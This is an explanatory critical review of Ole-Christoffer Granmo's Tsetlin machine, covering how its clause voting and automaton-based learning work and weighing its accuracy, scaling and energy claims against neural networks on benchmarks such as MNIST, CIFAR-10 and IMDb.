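# Criticisms and limitations of Ole-Christoffer Granmo's Tsetlin machine program

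## What is a Tsetlin machine, and what does Granmo claim for it?

A Tsetlin machine (TM) is a machine-learning method that classifies things using many short logical rules. Each rule checks whether certain true/false features hold, and the rules that fit an example vote on its class. Ole-Christoffer Granmo, a computer scientist at the University of Agder in Norway, published the method in 2018 as an alternative to neural networks, the technique behind ChatGPT and most other current AI. He argues that people can read what a TM has learned and that it needs little computing power. It is unclear how far these claims hold beyond small problems, and much of the evidence on the method's limits comes from papers by Granmo and his collaborators.

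Granmo is the founding director of Agder's Centre for Artificial Intelligence Research (CAIR). In 2022 the Norwegian Artificial Intelligence Consortium gave him its award for the AI research paper of the decade. According to *About the author*, the biography on his textbook's website, he co-founded the consortium.

*The Tsetlin Machine* (Granmo, 2018) builds on the Tsetlin automaton, which the Soviet mathematician Mikhail Tsetlin developed in the early 1960s. The automaton is a counter that chooses between two actions and moves up or down in response to rewards and penalties. A single automaton reliably learns the better action, but hard problems need teams of them, and each member's partly random choices add noise for the rest. This noise grows with the size of the team, which had kept such systems small. Granmo contributed a feedback scheme that lets thousands of automata work together,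 each responsible for one small piece of a logical rule.

### From input to answer

A TM accepts only true/false features, so any other data must first be converted into them, a step called Booleanisation. For MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Granmo set every pixel brighter than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 to 1 and every other pixel to 0. A measurement can become a series of tests such as "perimeter at least 105.9". Booleanisation loses some information, and Granmo counts the loss of grey tones as a disadvantage in his MNIST comparison.

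Each feature then yields two literals, the feature itself and its negation, so 12 features make 24 literals. A clause is an AND of some of these literals, so it matches an input when all of its literals are true. Half the clauses vote for a class and half vote against it. The class sum is the number of matching clauses for the class minus the number of matching clauses against it. When there are several classes, each has its own clauses, and the machine predicts the class with the largest sum. In the simplest version, with one yes/no output, a sum of zero or more means yes.

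The usual small example is XOR, where the answer is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is true. It is a good test because neither input carries any information about the answer by itself. Granmo made it harder by adding ten random features to the two relevant ones and flipping 40% of the answers. Thambawita, Halvorsen and Granmo (2026), in *torchtsetlin*, a software library for TMs, use the same task as their introductory example. Their program prints two learned rules: "IF x0 AND NOT x1 THEN 1" and "IF x1 AND NOT x0 THEN 1". Granmo's 2018 paper lists the same two clauses, under slightly different variable names, together with two that vote against the answer 1. With all four in place, the votes for two different inputs come out like this:

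| Clause | Direction of vote | x0 = 1, x1 = 0 | x0 = 1, x1 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x0 AND NOT x1 | for | +1 | 0 |
| x1 AND NOT x0 | for | 0 | 0 |
| x0 AND x1 | against | 0 | −1 |
| NOT x0 AND NOT x1 | against | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | | +1, so the answer is 1 | −1, so the answer is 0 |

The machine needs the clauses against even though the two printed rules describe XOR completely. In this version a sum of zero counts as yes, so a machine with only those two rules would output 1 for every input. A trained machine also has more than four clauses (Granmo used 20 here), many of them copies or near-copies, so real sums are larger.

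### How it learns

A TM has to learn which literals belong in which clause. It assigns one Tsetlin automaton to each pairing of a clause with a literal. The XOR task therefore needs 20 × 24 = 480 automata. Granmo's MNIST machine had 40,000 clauses over 784 pixels, which required roughly 63 million automata.

Each automaton works like a counter that runs from, say, 1 to 100. Its literal is included in the clause only when the counter is above 50. Each counter starts next to this boundary, on a random side. Rewards move it further from the boundary, while penalties move it towards the boundary and eventually across. A counter far from the boundary needs many penalties to change its decision, so a few mislabelled examples do little harm. Granmo's textbook, *An Introduction to Tsetlin Machines* (2022), describes this as graded memory, with literals ranging from "maximally forgotten" to "maximally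 memorized".

Training goes through the examples one at a time and uses two kinds of feedback. For a clause that votes for a class, they work as follows. (For a clause that votes against it, the two swap roles.)

- Type I feedback applies when the example belongs to the class. If the clause matches, the counters of all true literals move towards inclusion with probability (s − 1)/s, and those of false literals move towards exclusion with probability 1/s. If the clause does not match, every literal's counter moves towards exclusion with probability 1/s. The clause thus loses conditions until it matches something, and then takes on the features of whatever it matches.
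- Type II feedback applies when the example does not belong to the class but the clause matches anyway. Every literal that is false for this example and absent from the clause moves one step towards inclusion. As soon as one of them gets in, the false match is gone.

The appendix to *Building Concise Logical Patterns by Constraining Tsetlin Machine Clause Size* illustrates this process with XOR. Suppose a clause for the answer 1 reads "NOT x0 AND NOT x1", and the training example is x0 = 0, x1 = 1, with the correct answer 1. The clause does not match, so Type I feedback occasionally moves its literals towards exclusion. Once NOT x1 drops out, the clause reads "NOT x0" and matches. The true literal x1 then moves towards inclusion at the higher rate, and the clause becomes "NOT x0 AND x1", one of the two correct rules.

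Type II feedback is less precise. If a clause consists of x0 alone and wrongly matches the input x0 = 1, x1 = 1, both NOT x0 and NOT x1 move towards inclusion because both are false for that input. But adding NOT x0 would create a contradiction, and the clause could never match anything. Type I feedback on the examples where x0 = 1 and x1 = 0 separates the two literals by moving NOT x1 towards inclusion and NOT x0 towards exclusion.

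The user sets two numbers that control learning. One of them, the specificity s, controls how detailed the clauses become. Under Type I feedback, a literal tends to stay in a clause only if the clause containing it matches more than 1/s of the class's training examples. A large s therefore allows long clauses for rare patterns, and a small s gives short, general ones. Granmo chose s = 3.9 for the noisy XOR task by trying values and measuring accuracy. This value suits the task because it puts the threshold at about 26%, and the correct clause "x0 AND NOT x1" matches 30% of the examples labelled 1. The wrong clause "x0 AND x1" matches only 20%, because of flipped labels, and the correct clause with one irrelevant literal added matches only 15%.

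All clauses share the same s, and Granmo identified this as a weakness at the outset. A task built from the board game *Axis & Allies* needed s = 40 for its finest patterns, so the machine had to learn the coarse patterns at that granularity too. He thought this might partly explain why the task took 10,000 clauses.

The voting margin T keeps the clauses from all learning the same pattern. When an example belongs to the class, each clause receives feedback with probability (T − v)/2T, where v is the current class sum, clipped to the range −T to T. With T = 2 and a sum of +1, the probability is one quarter. Once the sum reaches T, the probability is zero, because the machine already recognises the example by a sufficient margin, and the clauses remain free for examples it does not yet recognise. For examples outside the class, the probability is (T + v)/2T, and feedback stops when the sum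 falls to −T. A higher T requires more clauses to agree before feedback stops. On MNIST, Granmo found that a higher T combined with more clauses made learning faster, steadier and more accurate, but required more computation.

### The claims of 2018

Granmo called the Tsetlin machine's accuracy "competitive" with neural networks and five other standard techniques on five datasets, and said it needs less training data than neural networks do. The datasets were small even by 2018 standards. One held measurements of 150 flowers, and the largest, MNIST, had 70,000 images. The only neural networks he compared it with were plain ones. For MNIST, he left out convolutional networks, which scan an image patch by patch, and combinations of several models, in order to compare bare algorithms. That is a reasonable choice for a first paper, but it makes the claim narrower than "competitive" suggests.

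Granmo claimed that the learned clauses are relatively easy for people to interpret compared with a neural network, and he thought this could matter in safety-critical fields such as medicine. He supported the claim with two examples, the four XOR clauses and a small grid of zeros, ones and wildcards that the machine had learned for the handwritten digit 1. He did not test whether people who read a trained model could predict what it would do or find its mistakes.

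The case for a TM's computational efficiency rests on its design. Evaluating a clause takes only AND, OR and NOT operations on bits, while a neural network multiplies and adds many numbers. After training, a TM can also discard its counters and keep one bit per automaton, for "in" or "out". Granmo reported that storing the automata as bit sequences made his MNIST machine use about ten times less memory and classify eight times faster. Those figures compare two ways of programming a TM. He did not compare the TM's energy use or speed with a neural network's.

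Granmo's boldest claim was the theoretical one that TM learning proceeds "without local optima". A local optimum is a state that no small change improves, although a better one exists elsewhere. Neural networks can get stuck in one because training adjusts their parameters step by step to reduce error. Granmo described TM learning as a game among automata, in which a Nash equilibrium is a state where no single automaton gains by switching its action. He based his claim on the argument that the equilibria of this game coincide with the clauses that give the best possible accuracy. He also argued that the machine reaches such a solution with probability arbitrarily close to 1, and offered what he called a sketch of a proof for this last step.

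Later statements from Granmo's circle vary widely in strength. CAIR's *Tsetlin Machine* page presents the method as a tool for "Green and Democratic AI" and says that both the learned model and the learning process are easy to follow. The University of Agder's *Artificial intelligence from UiA at technology exhibition* announced that researchers around the world had confirmed the TM to be faster, simpler and more precise than deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. Thambawita and colleagues, including Granmo, were far more modest in 2026, granting that deep networks deliver accuracy and presenting the TM as a different trade-off, easier to audit and less demanding to run on small devices.

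### The argument against neural networks

Granmo has also made his case to the general public, where he criticizes neural networks as much as he argues for the TM. In sciencenorway.no's *Can a Norwegian invention revolutionise artificial intelligence?* he objects that neural networks have become too complex to understand, because the basis for an answer is spread over thousands of tiny pieces. The article also presents the TM as a remedy for their heavy use of computing power and energy. Granmo says neural networks are also biased because they amplify whatever is most common in their data, so that medical AI works well for white men and overlooks other groups. He acknowledges that the TM is not ready yet and has "20–30 years of research" to catch up on.

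The same article also quotes Robert Jenssen, a professor of machine learning at UiT the Arctic University of Norway, who said he did not know the TM well and did not dismiss it. But he thinks researchers can fix much of this within neural networks. Building in what doctors already know reduces the training data a network needs, and therefore the energy, and researchers can calculate which parts of an input the network gives most weight to. This leaves Granmo with the narrower point that such a calculation explains an answer afterwards, while a TM's clauses are the procedure that produces it.

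The argument about bias is the weakest of the three. Granmo does not explain in the interview why a TM trained on the same skewed records would serve the overlooked groups any better. The feedback rules give some reason to doubt that it would, since a clause tends to keep its literals only if it matches more than 1/s of its class, which also favours common patterns. The margin T counteracts this by freeing clauses for examples that the machine still gets wrong. Experiments would have to show which effect is stronger in practice. Readable rules might at least make a bias easier to notice.

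Granmo has a commercial interest in the success of TMs. Literal Labs' *Professor Ole-Christoffer Granmo* profile lists him as chair of the company's Technical Steering Committee and as co-founder of two other firms, Anzyz Technologies and Tsense Intelligent Healthcare. Literal Labs, based in Newcastle, England, grew out of joint research by Newcastle University and CAIR. Its *Fast, efficient, and explainable AI using logic* describes the company's technique as a combination of propositional logic, binarisation and TMs. Its main product, ModelMill, is a cloud platform that trains "Logic-Based Networks" on a customer's data and converts them into code for small devices. Joosting's *Literal Labs in funding for energy-efficient logic-based AI models* reported that the company had raised £4.6 million to bring the technology to market. The company advertises speed, low energy use and explainability,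 much the same advantages that Granmo defends in his papers, so results from people outside the group deserve extra weight.

The company's newest product, Whittle, is a different kind of product. Business Matters' *Newcastle AI lab Literal Labs shrinks Alibaba model to 2GB with Whittle* (2026) describes it as a ternary language model, which usually means a neural network whose weights take only three values.

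## How accurate is it compared with neural networks?

Tsetlin machines are nearly as accurate as neural networks on small greyscale images but much less accurate on colour photographs. Granmo and his collaborators acknowledge this gap and have spent several years trying to narrow it. However, some of their papers use weaker neural networks for comparison than the headline results suggest.

### Small greyscale images

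TMs do best on MNIST. When Thambawita and colleagues compared six TM libraries in 2026, plain machines usually classified about 98% of the test digits correctly. Convolutional TMs, whose clauses match patterns in small patches of an image, reached 99.1%. On Fashion-MNIST, a harder collection of clothing pictures in the same format, the best average was 90.1%. The team used published settings from earlier TM work and measured accuracy at the end of training, not at its peak. One library's weighted machine therefore scored 10.5% on MNIST, about what guessing would give, although it had reached 97.5% by the sixth pass through the data.

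That comparison includes no neural network. Neither do the experiments in *Loss-Guided Tsetlin Machines* (Shende, Helin and colleagues, 2026), which reports 98.55 to 98.75% on MNIST and 90.3 to 90.5% on Fashion-MNIST. Neural networks passed these scores long ago. *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012) reported 99.77% on MNIST with a committee of 35 convolutional networks. A TM at 99.1% makes about four times as many mistakes as that committee.

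The highest TM score on Fashion-MNIST, 94.68%, comes from outside Granmo's group. Hnilov, an independent researcher, reports it in *Fuzzy-Pattern Tsetlin Machine* (2025) for a variant (FPTM) in which a clause still casts a reduced vote when some of its literals fail. He ran fixed edge-detecting filters over the images before training and added flipped, rotated and zoomed copies. He says the result beats Inception-v3, a well-known neural network, but Zhong, Zheng and colleagues reached about 96% with a neural network in *Random Erasing Data Augmentation* (2017).

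### Colour photographs

CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, divided equally among ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. TM developers use it to track their progress. Grønningsæter, Smørvik and Granmo (2024) summarise the earlier results in *An Optimized Toolbox for Advanced Image Processing with Tsetlin Machine Composites*. In 2020 two students at Agder reached 60.7% accuracy with a convolutional TM on a modified version of the dataset. In 2023 Sharma and colleagues reached 75.1% with Drop Clause, which randomly leaves out clauses during training to keep the machine from fitting the training images too closely. It also saves time because there are fewer clauses to check. Grønningsæter and colleagues then reached 82.8% by combining 22 machines, the best of which reached 75.4% alone.

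More ordinary Tsetlin machines (TMs) score lower on CIFAR-10. In *Uncertainty Quantification in the Tsetlin Machine* (July 2025), Helin, Jiao and colleagues put the expected accuracy of a single convolutional TM at 60 to 70%, and their own reached 65%. They still named 82.8% as the best TM result. Neither Thambawita and colleagues nor Shende and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 in their November 2026 papers.

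Booleanisation accounts for some of the difficulty. A colour pixel has red, green and blue channels, each with 256 levels of brightness. One common encoding, adaptive Gaussian thresholding, reduces each channel to one bit recording whether the pixel is brighter than a weighted average of its surroundings. This preserves outlines but loses most of the colour. A colour thermometer keeps more by comparing each channel with fixed thresholds, typically eight, and storing one bit for each, but eight thresholds distinguish at most nine levels of brightness.

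Helin and colleagues found that the test images matching the fewest clauses tended to have low contrast with one setting and had little variation in colour with another. This may be because most pixel values in such an image fall between the same few thresholds, so the bits carry little information. The team suggests evening out the contrast before Booleanisation, but has not tested whether this helps.

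People also have to choose the encoding. The 2024 toolbox uses seven, including Canny edge detection and the histogram of oriented gradients, which counts the directions of edges in each part of an image. Researchers designed both by hand decades ago, so a TM that uses them relies partly on human-designed features, whereas a convolutional neural network learns its filters from the training images. The choice of encoding greatly affects accuracy. At the smallest size Grønningsæter and colleagues tested, a machine with colour thermometers reached 64.5% and one with Canny edges 48.7%.

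### Granmo's reply: teams of machines

Granmo (2023) acknowledges in *TMComposites* that the TM "struggles" to match the best results on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. He observes that a TM's strengths depend on how its input is encoded. A machine trained on thresholded images did well on large shapes and badly on colour texture, while one trained on colour thermometers did the opposite. His remedy, the TM Composite, trains such machines separately and adds up their votes.

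Raw class sums are not comparable between machines, because one machine may have sums in the thousands and another in the tens. The composite therefore divides c(t, *i*), machine *t*'s sum for class *i*, by α(t), the difference between the largest and smallest sums that the machine produces over all inputs. The composite's score for class *i* is the sum of c(t, *i*)/α(t) over all machines, and it predicts the class with the highest score.

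Suppose machine A has a range of 1,000 and gives 300 to "cat" and 240 to "dog", while machine B has a range of 100 and gives −10 to "cat" and 40 to "dog". Adding the raw sums gives 290 for cat and 280 for dog, so cat wins. After normalisation, cat gets 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 and dog gets 0.24 + 0.40 = 0.64. Dog now wins because machine A's normalised scores favour cat by only 0.06, while machine B's favour dog by 0.50.

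Granmo combined four machines this way. Individually they scored between 57.0 and 63.5% on CIFAR-10, and together they scored 75.1%. The combination also reached 52.2% on CIFAR-100, nine points above its best single machine, and 93.0% on Fashion-MNIST, a gain of two points. So the machines complement each other, but the method does not give more weight to those that are more often right. Granmo lists such weighting as an open question.

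Results from the 2024 toolbox suggest that this approach has diminishing returns. With 22 machines of the smallest size, the composite reached 79.5%. Making every machine 32 times larger raised that to 82.8%, and the last doubling added 0.1 points. The published score may also be slightly too high. Grønningsæter and colleagues chose their settings by searching for the highest accuracy, and they describe a training set and a test set but no validation set for that search. If they searched on the test images, the settings are partly fitted to those images.

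### Neural networks trained on the same images

Grønningsæter and colleagues accept that interpretable methods "fall short" of the best neural networks, and they credit the Vision Transformer, a network with 632 million parameters, with 99.9%. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), which introduced that network, reports 99.5% on CIFAR-10. The network had first trained on about 300 million other images, so the comparison is unfair to the TM.

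Networks trained on CIFAR-10 alone are a better test, and they are also clearly more accurate. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), He, Zhang and colleagues got about 91% from a 20-layer network with only 270,000 parameters. The TM composite makes roughly twice as many mistakes as that small network, which appeared nine years earlier. In *Wide Residual Networks* (2016), Zagoruyko and Komodakis reached 96% on CIFAR-10 and about 81% on CIFAR-100, where the TM composite reaches 52.2%.

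Unlike these networks, some neural networks avoid most ordinary arithmetic, as a TM is designed to do. A binarised network restricts its weights and internal signals to two values, so simple bit operations replace most multiplications. Courbariaux, Hubara and colleagues got about 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 this way in *Binarized Neural Networks* (2016).

Logic gate networks are even closer to TMs. During training, each node holds a weighted mixture of two-input gates (AND, OR, XOR and so on), which ordinary neural network training can adjust. Afterwards each node keeps only the gate with the most weight, so the finished model is a pure logic circuit. Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues, in *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2024), reached 86.3% accuracy with 61 million gates.

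| System, trained on CIFAR-10 alone | Year | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional TM | 2020 | 60.7% |
| Convolutional TM with Drop Clause | 2023 | 75.1% |
| Composite of 4 TMs | 2023 | 75.1% |
| Best single TM in the toolbox | 2024 | 75.4% |
| Composite of 22 TMs | 2024 | 82.8% |
| Convolutional logic gate network | 2024 | 86.3% |
| Binarised neural network | 2016 | about 90% |
| 20-layer residual network | 2015 | about 91% |
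| Wide residual network | 2016 | 96% |

The logic gate result matters most for Granmo's case. Its circuit, like a TM, takes bits as input and computes using only logic, so neither Booleanisation nor the lack of arithmetic can fully explain why TMs score lower. The more likely causes are the way TMs learn and the flat form of their clauses, though no experiment has separated the two. A circuit of 61 million gates is hardly readable, so a TM could still be easier to read.

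### The comparisons in the GraphTM paper

Granmo's group has also tried to get beyond flat clauses. *The Tsetlin Machine Goes Deep* (Granmo, Abdelwahab and colleagues, 2025, revised May 2026) introduced the Graph Tsetlin machine (GraphTM), a layered version for graph data (nodes connected by links). The paper reports several favourable comparisons, but three look weaker on inspection.

The first is a gain on CIFAR-10, where GraphTM scored 70.28% and a convolutional TM 66.42%. GraphTM received two encodings of every image, thresholding and colour thermometers, while the convolutional TM received only thresholding. The paper gives this as the likely reason for the gain. GraphTM's layers cannot explain it, because the nodes in this test had no links and passed no messages. In the 2024 toolbox, switching a single machine from thresholding to colour thermometers raised accuracy by five to seven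 points at every size, more than GraphTM's advantage here. GraphTM scored lower than the convolutional TM on the two easier datasets, by half a point on MNIST and 4.5 points on Fashion-MNIST (87.07% against 91.57%).

The second concerns speed. The task was to identify which of five viruses a stretch of genetic code came from, and the abstract says that GraphTM trained about 2.5 times faster than a graph convolutional network (GCN), a neural network for graph data. The revised paper notes that the GCN trained on one sample at a time, which wastes most of the capacity of a graphics processor. The same table contains a better rival, a BiLSTM-CNN, which combines a network that reads the sequence in both directions with a convolutional one. It was both faster than GraphTM and slightly more accurate:

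| Method | Test accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| GraphTM, two layers | 95.14% | 84.37 s |
| GCN | 96.35% | 226.36 s |
| BiLSTM-CNN | 95.44% | 32.65 s |
| GRU, a simpler sequence network | 94.05% | 25.47 s |

GraphTM's accuracy is respectable here. The table gives no reason to prefer it on speed unless the only alternative is that particular GCN.

The third comparison is the most troubling because its ranking reversed when the paper was revised. In 2025 Granmo and colleagues tested how well GraphTM and other methods, including a graph convolutional network (GCN), predict customers' ratings of Amazon products after noise is added to the data. With 20% noise, the first version of the paper gave GraphTM 78.17% and the GCN 66.23%. The revised version gives GraphTM 78.73% and the GCN 83.45%. Granmo and colleagues do not explain why the GCN's score rose by 17 points. The GCN may have been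 better tuned for the revision, in which case GraphTM's original advantage came from comparing it with a badly trained network.

In August 2025, Hnilov repeated the old figure of 66.23% for the GCN and concluded that his FPTM, at 85.22%, significantly outperformed it. Against the revised figure, his lead shrinks from 19 points to less than two. Even that lead is uncertain, because the two experiments may differ in other ways.

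GraphTM also had mixed results against graph networks on a version of MNIST that turns each digit into a graph of irregular patches. It reached 89.24% accuracy, while the two older graph networks that Granmo and colleagues compared it with reached 75.62% and 91.11%.

### Confidence and rare cases

A classifier that makes many mistakes can still be useful if users can tell which of its answers to trust, and TMs do reasonably well at this. Granmo ranked the CIFAR-100 test images by the size of the winning class sum and found that accuracy rose with it, eventually reaching 100%. Helin and colleagues turned class sums into a score between 0 and 1. Their CIFAR-10 machine correctly classified 65% of all test images and 93% of those with a score of at least 0.6. Only 1,231 of the 10,000 images scored that high, so a user who required that score would need another way to classify the other 88%.

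They also compared a TM with a small neural network on artificial data consisting of two overlapping half-moons of points. Far from any training data, the TM's score moved towards 0.5, which indicates uncertainty, while the neural network still made confident predictions. This is a useful property, but the effect weakened when they raised the specificity s, and a two-dimensional toy problem is weak evidence of how a TM would behave on photographs.

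Rare cases are harder for TMs. Shende and colleagues trained TMs to recognise 40 attributes in photographs of faces and measured success by F1, which is high only if a model finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms. The standard TM scored 91.5% on "no beard", which applies to 83% of the images, and 30.0% on "bald", which applies to 2.3%. They replaced the standard feedback rule, which uses a voting margin T, with a loss function, an explicit error measure of the kind neural networks minimise. With a loss designed for unbalanced data, the score for "bald" rose to 57.4%.

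This is relevant to Granmo's complaint that neural networks amplify whatever is most common in their data. The standard TM also did far worse on rare attributes, which shows that rule-based learning does not prevent the problem by itself. The remedy came from neural network research. Rare attributes are difficult for any method, and the experiment included no neural network, so it does not show whether TMs or neural networks handle them better.

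### The energy reply

Granmo's collaborators respond to the accuracy gap mainly by pointing to the resources neural networks use. Grønningsæter and colleagues cite an estimate that training a transformer with 213 million parameters emits as much carbon as five cars over their lifetimes. This is a poor example because Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019), calculated that figure for an automated search through many designs of a language model. They estimated that training such a transformer once emits less than a thousandth as much.

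The better argument for TMs is that trained models can run efficiently on small devices. Thambawita and colleagues point to TM chips that recognise spoken keywords using only microwatts of power, and Shende and colleagues cite a 2026 review that reports savings in computation and memory over comparable neural networks. Losing a few points of accuracy may be acceptable if a sensor has to run for years on a battery.

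But the low-energy TMs and the accurate TMs are different machines. Granmo hopes that composites will become an "ultra-low energy" alternative to deep learning, but neither he nor Grønningsæter and colleagues measured a composite's energy use. The composite that reached 82.8% accuracy runs 22 large machines on every picture. At the other extreme, *A Tsetlin Machine Image Classification Accelerator on a Flexible Substrate* (2025) describes a design for recognising digits of 8 by 8 pixels. The full-scale model averaged 98% accuracy, and a compact one with a fifth of the clauses averaged 89%.

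Binarised and logic gate networks are also designed for small devices, so the claim that TMs use less energy should be checked against them. A fair comparison would measure the energy each uses on the same hardware at equal accuracy.

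## How far has it been scaled, and who uses it?

The most accurate Tsetlin machines (TMs) tend to be large, so it matters how fast their resource requirements grow. Memory use depends on the number of automata, which is clauses × 2 × features when there is one automaton per clause and literal. The C libraries and the newer torchtsetlin store each automaton in one byte.

The largest model that Thambawita and colleagues trained for their comparison of TM libraries classifies IMDb film reviews as positive or negative. It has 20,000 clauses and 5,000 features, each recording whether a certain word or pair of words appears. Each clause has one automaton for each feature and another for its negation, so the model has 20,000 × 10,000 = 200 million automata, which take up 200 MB. Training used about 3.5 GB on a graphics processor (GPU) because the software also stores intermediate results. The finished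 model needs only one bit per automaton, or 25 MB, which fits on a laptop but not on a typical microcontroller.

Tsetlin machines would need far more memory for images without convolution. Shende and colleagues trained 80,000 clauses on CelebA, which has 162,770 training photographs of faces, after shrinking the images to 64 by 64 pixels. With eight thresholds per colour channel, each photograph has 98,304 features, so clauses covering whole photographs would take 15.7 GB. A convolutional clause covers only a 3-by-3-pixel patch and its position, which reduces the total to roughly 50 MB.

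A convolutional TM needs more computation than a plain one because it has to compare every clause with 3,844 patches per photograph. Thambawita and colleagues timed both on MNIST, using one processor thread and 2,000 clauses per class. The plain TM took 9 seconds to go through the training images once, and the convolutional TM took 354 seconds. Accuracy rose from 98.0% to 99.1%.

Helin and colleagues reached 65% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 100 passes through the data, which took five minutes each and about eight hours in total on one GPU.

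There appears to be no published TM result on ImageNet, the collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes that became the standard test of image recognition in the 2010s. Helin and colleagues' times allow a rough estimate of how long training would take. At the usual 224 by 224 pixels, an ImageNet picture contains 55 times as many 3-by-3 patches as a CIFAR-10 picture, and there are 26 times as many pictures. If the time grows in proportion, one pass would take five days and 100 passes about 16 months, even before adding clauses for the extra classes. Newer GPUs and faster software might cut this to weeks. An ImageNet experiment would therefore take a university group a lot of computing time, but it would not be impossible.

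### Faster training

The developers' first major response to concerns about speed was a parallel design that Abeyrathna, Granmo and colleagues presented in 2021 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. A clause's chance of receiving feedback depends on the class sum, so the machine normally has to evaluate all clauses before any of them can learn. The parallel design lets clauses learn from slightly outdated sums. In the University of Agder article *Machine can warn about critical illness and money fraud in seconds*, Granmo says this made the machine up to 50 times faster. The article's introduction changes this into a comparison with people, "50 times faster and more accurately than a human".

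The title of the 2021 paper promises "almost constant-time scaling", meaning that extra clauses add little time. Thambawita and colleagues later timed the library built on that design, together with their own torchtsetlin. The table shows how long each took to build a model, train it on MNIST for five passes and test it after each pass:

| Clauses per class | 2021 parallel library | torchtsetlin, batches of 100 |
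|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.3 s | 1.9 s |
| 100 | 27.7 s | 1.9 s |
| 1,000 | 31.3 s | 2.0 s |
| 2,000 | 37.7 s | 2.3 s |
| 5,000 | 90.2 s | 3.0 s |

The older library comes close to the promised scaling between 100 and 2,000 clauses, where running twenty times as many clauses takes only a third longer. Above 2,000, the time grows almost in proportion to the number of clauses, probably because the GPU has no spare capacity left.

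torchtsetlin, released in 2026, gains speed by learning from several examples at once. It evaluates a whole batch against the same automata, counts how many chances each automaton gets to move, draws the total movement at random and applies it in one step. On all but the two smallest of ten benchmarks, it trained 2.4 to 10.9 times faster than the 2021 library, the fastest earlier one for GPUs.

Those figures are for batches of 100, while the documentation recommends 16 to 64. With batches of 16 or 32, torchtsetlin was 2.0 to 5.2 times faster on the MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and IMDb benchmarks. Large batches can reduce accuracy because the class sums stay fixed until the batch ends, so many examples can push the same automaton too far. On a small image version of XOR, accuracy was about 99.6% with batches of up to 50, 92.5% with 100 and 60.5% with 500. Large batches can also make training slower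 overall. A convolutional TM with 64,000 clauses per class reached its best result on MNIST after 1.75 GPU hours with batches of 16 and after 14.1 hours with batches of 1,024. This limits how much TMs can gain from spreading very large batches over many GPUs, a common way to speed up neural network training.

Thambawita and colleagues used only benchmarks published with earlier Tsetlin machine libraries or in their papers, to avoid favouring their own software. The hardest are MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, IMDb and a set of Californian housing prices. The choice was fair, and it shows that the field's usual tests are small.

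### Do larger machines work better?

More clauses do not always help. In the same MNIST study, convolutional TMs scored 99.0 to 99.3% with 1,000 to 64,000 clauses per class, as long as the batches were small. MNIST leaves little room for improvement, but the composites on CIFAR-10 also levelled off, at about 83%.

Shende and colleagues found a different problem on three of their datasets: CelebA, 120,000 news articles and 43,400 short texts labelled with emotions. The standard TM did best within the first few passes, and then its accuracy fell on both training data and new data. The team describes this as degradation of the model itself. It differs from ordinary overfitting, where a model keeps improving on its training data while getting worse on new data. Their version with an explicit loss function did not have this problem. They tuned both versions only lightly, so better settings might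 also help the standard TM.

GraphTM has its own scaling problem. Its clauses pass messages between the nodes of a graph, and all the messages arriving at a node share one bit string of fixed length. On an XOR task with up to 500 symbols, Granmo and colleagues found that 2,000 clauses did worse than 1,000 even with the longest bit string, possibly because too many messages overlapped. On the virus task, accuracy fell from 95.9% to 93.0% as they lengthened the genetic sequences from 1,000 to 6,000 letters. But increasing the training data from 10,000 to 25,000 sequences raised accuracy from 94.6% to 97.0%.

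### Text classification

A standard TM represents a text as a "bag of words", a record of which words occur but not their order. *LLM-Guided Semantic Bootstrapping for Interpretable Text Classification with Tsetlin Machines* (Gao, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a review that reads "A crazy ride with a twisted ending." Preprocessing drops "crazy" and "twisted" because they are rare, and the remaining words, "ride" and "ending", do not show whether the reviewer liked the film. The machine also cannot detect that two words mean nearly the same unless its training data shows it.

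GraphTM can use word order because it treats each word as a node and links it to every other word, recording the distance and direction between them. A 200-word review therefore needs nearly 40,000 links. Granmo and colleagues report 88.15% accuracy on IMDb, compared with 89.19% for a graph neural network and 84.60% for a standard TM. GraphTM also scored higher than the standard TM on MPQA, a collection of annotated opinions (81.77% to 70.06%), but slightly lower on Yelp reviews (85.24% to 86.69%).

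The IMDb gain looks doubtful beside other results:

| System | Accuracy on IMDb |
|---|---|
| Standard TM, as tested by Granmo and colleagues | 84.60% |
| GraphTM | 88.15% |
| Weighted TM, as tested by Thambawita and colleagues | 88.39% |
| Loss-guided TM of Shende and colleagues | 88.61% |
| Graph neural network | 89.19% |
| FPTM of Hnilov | 90.15% |
| Standard TM, as listed by Gao and colleagues | 90.62% |
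| TM guided by a large language model | 92.10% |
| BERT | 93.46% |

These figures are only roughly comparable because the features and settings differ. But several TMs that ignore word order (except, in some cases, within adjacent pairs) did at least as well as GraphTM, so GraphTM's layers may have contributed less than they appeared to in the original comparison.

Hnilov's Fuzzy-Pattern Tsetlin Machine (FPTM) is the best answer to concerns about memory and training time. On IMDb, it needed only one clause per class, fit in 50 KB and trained in 45 seconds, compared with four hours for an earlier variant in which classes share clauses.

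BERT, the best system in the table, is a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. It dates from 2018, and newer transformers do better. The gap is wider on SST-2, a set of short phrases from film reviews, where Gao and colleagues list 94.00% for BERT and 75.61% for a standard TM. A bag of words contains little information when the text is short.

Gao and colleagues narrowed the gap by using GPT-4o, a large language model. They used it to list reasons a text might belong to a class, such as a review being positive because of the plot, and to write 200 example texts for each reason. A TM learned typical words from these texts, and the researchers added those words to the real data as extra features. A standard TM then scored 85.24% on SST-2. The final classifier runs without GPT-4o, but much of its information about related words comes from a neural network. Gao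 and colleagues did not test how much each step contributed.

### Following instructions and generating text

Granmo and colleagues also tested GraphTM on instructions such as "Delete the first image. Bring it back in last place." The task has three kinds of action but more than 9,000 wordings, and GraphTM must predict which image ends up in a given position. After five instructions, it was right 57.92% of the time, while three older methods scored at most 37.3%. After three instructions, it scored 64.14%, and two of the three older methods did better.

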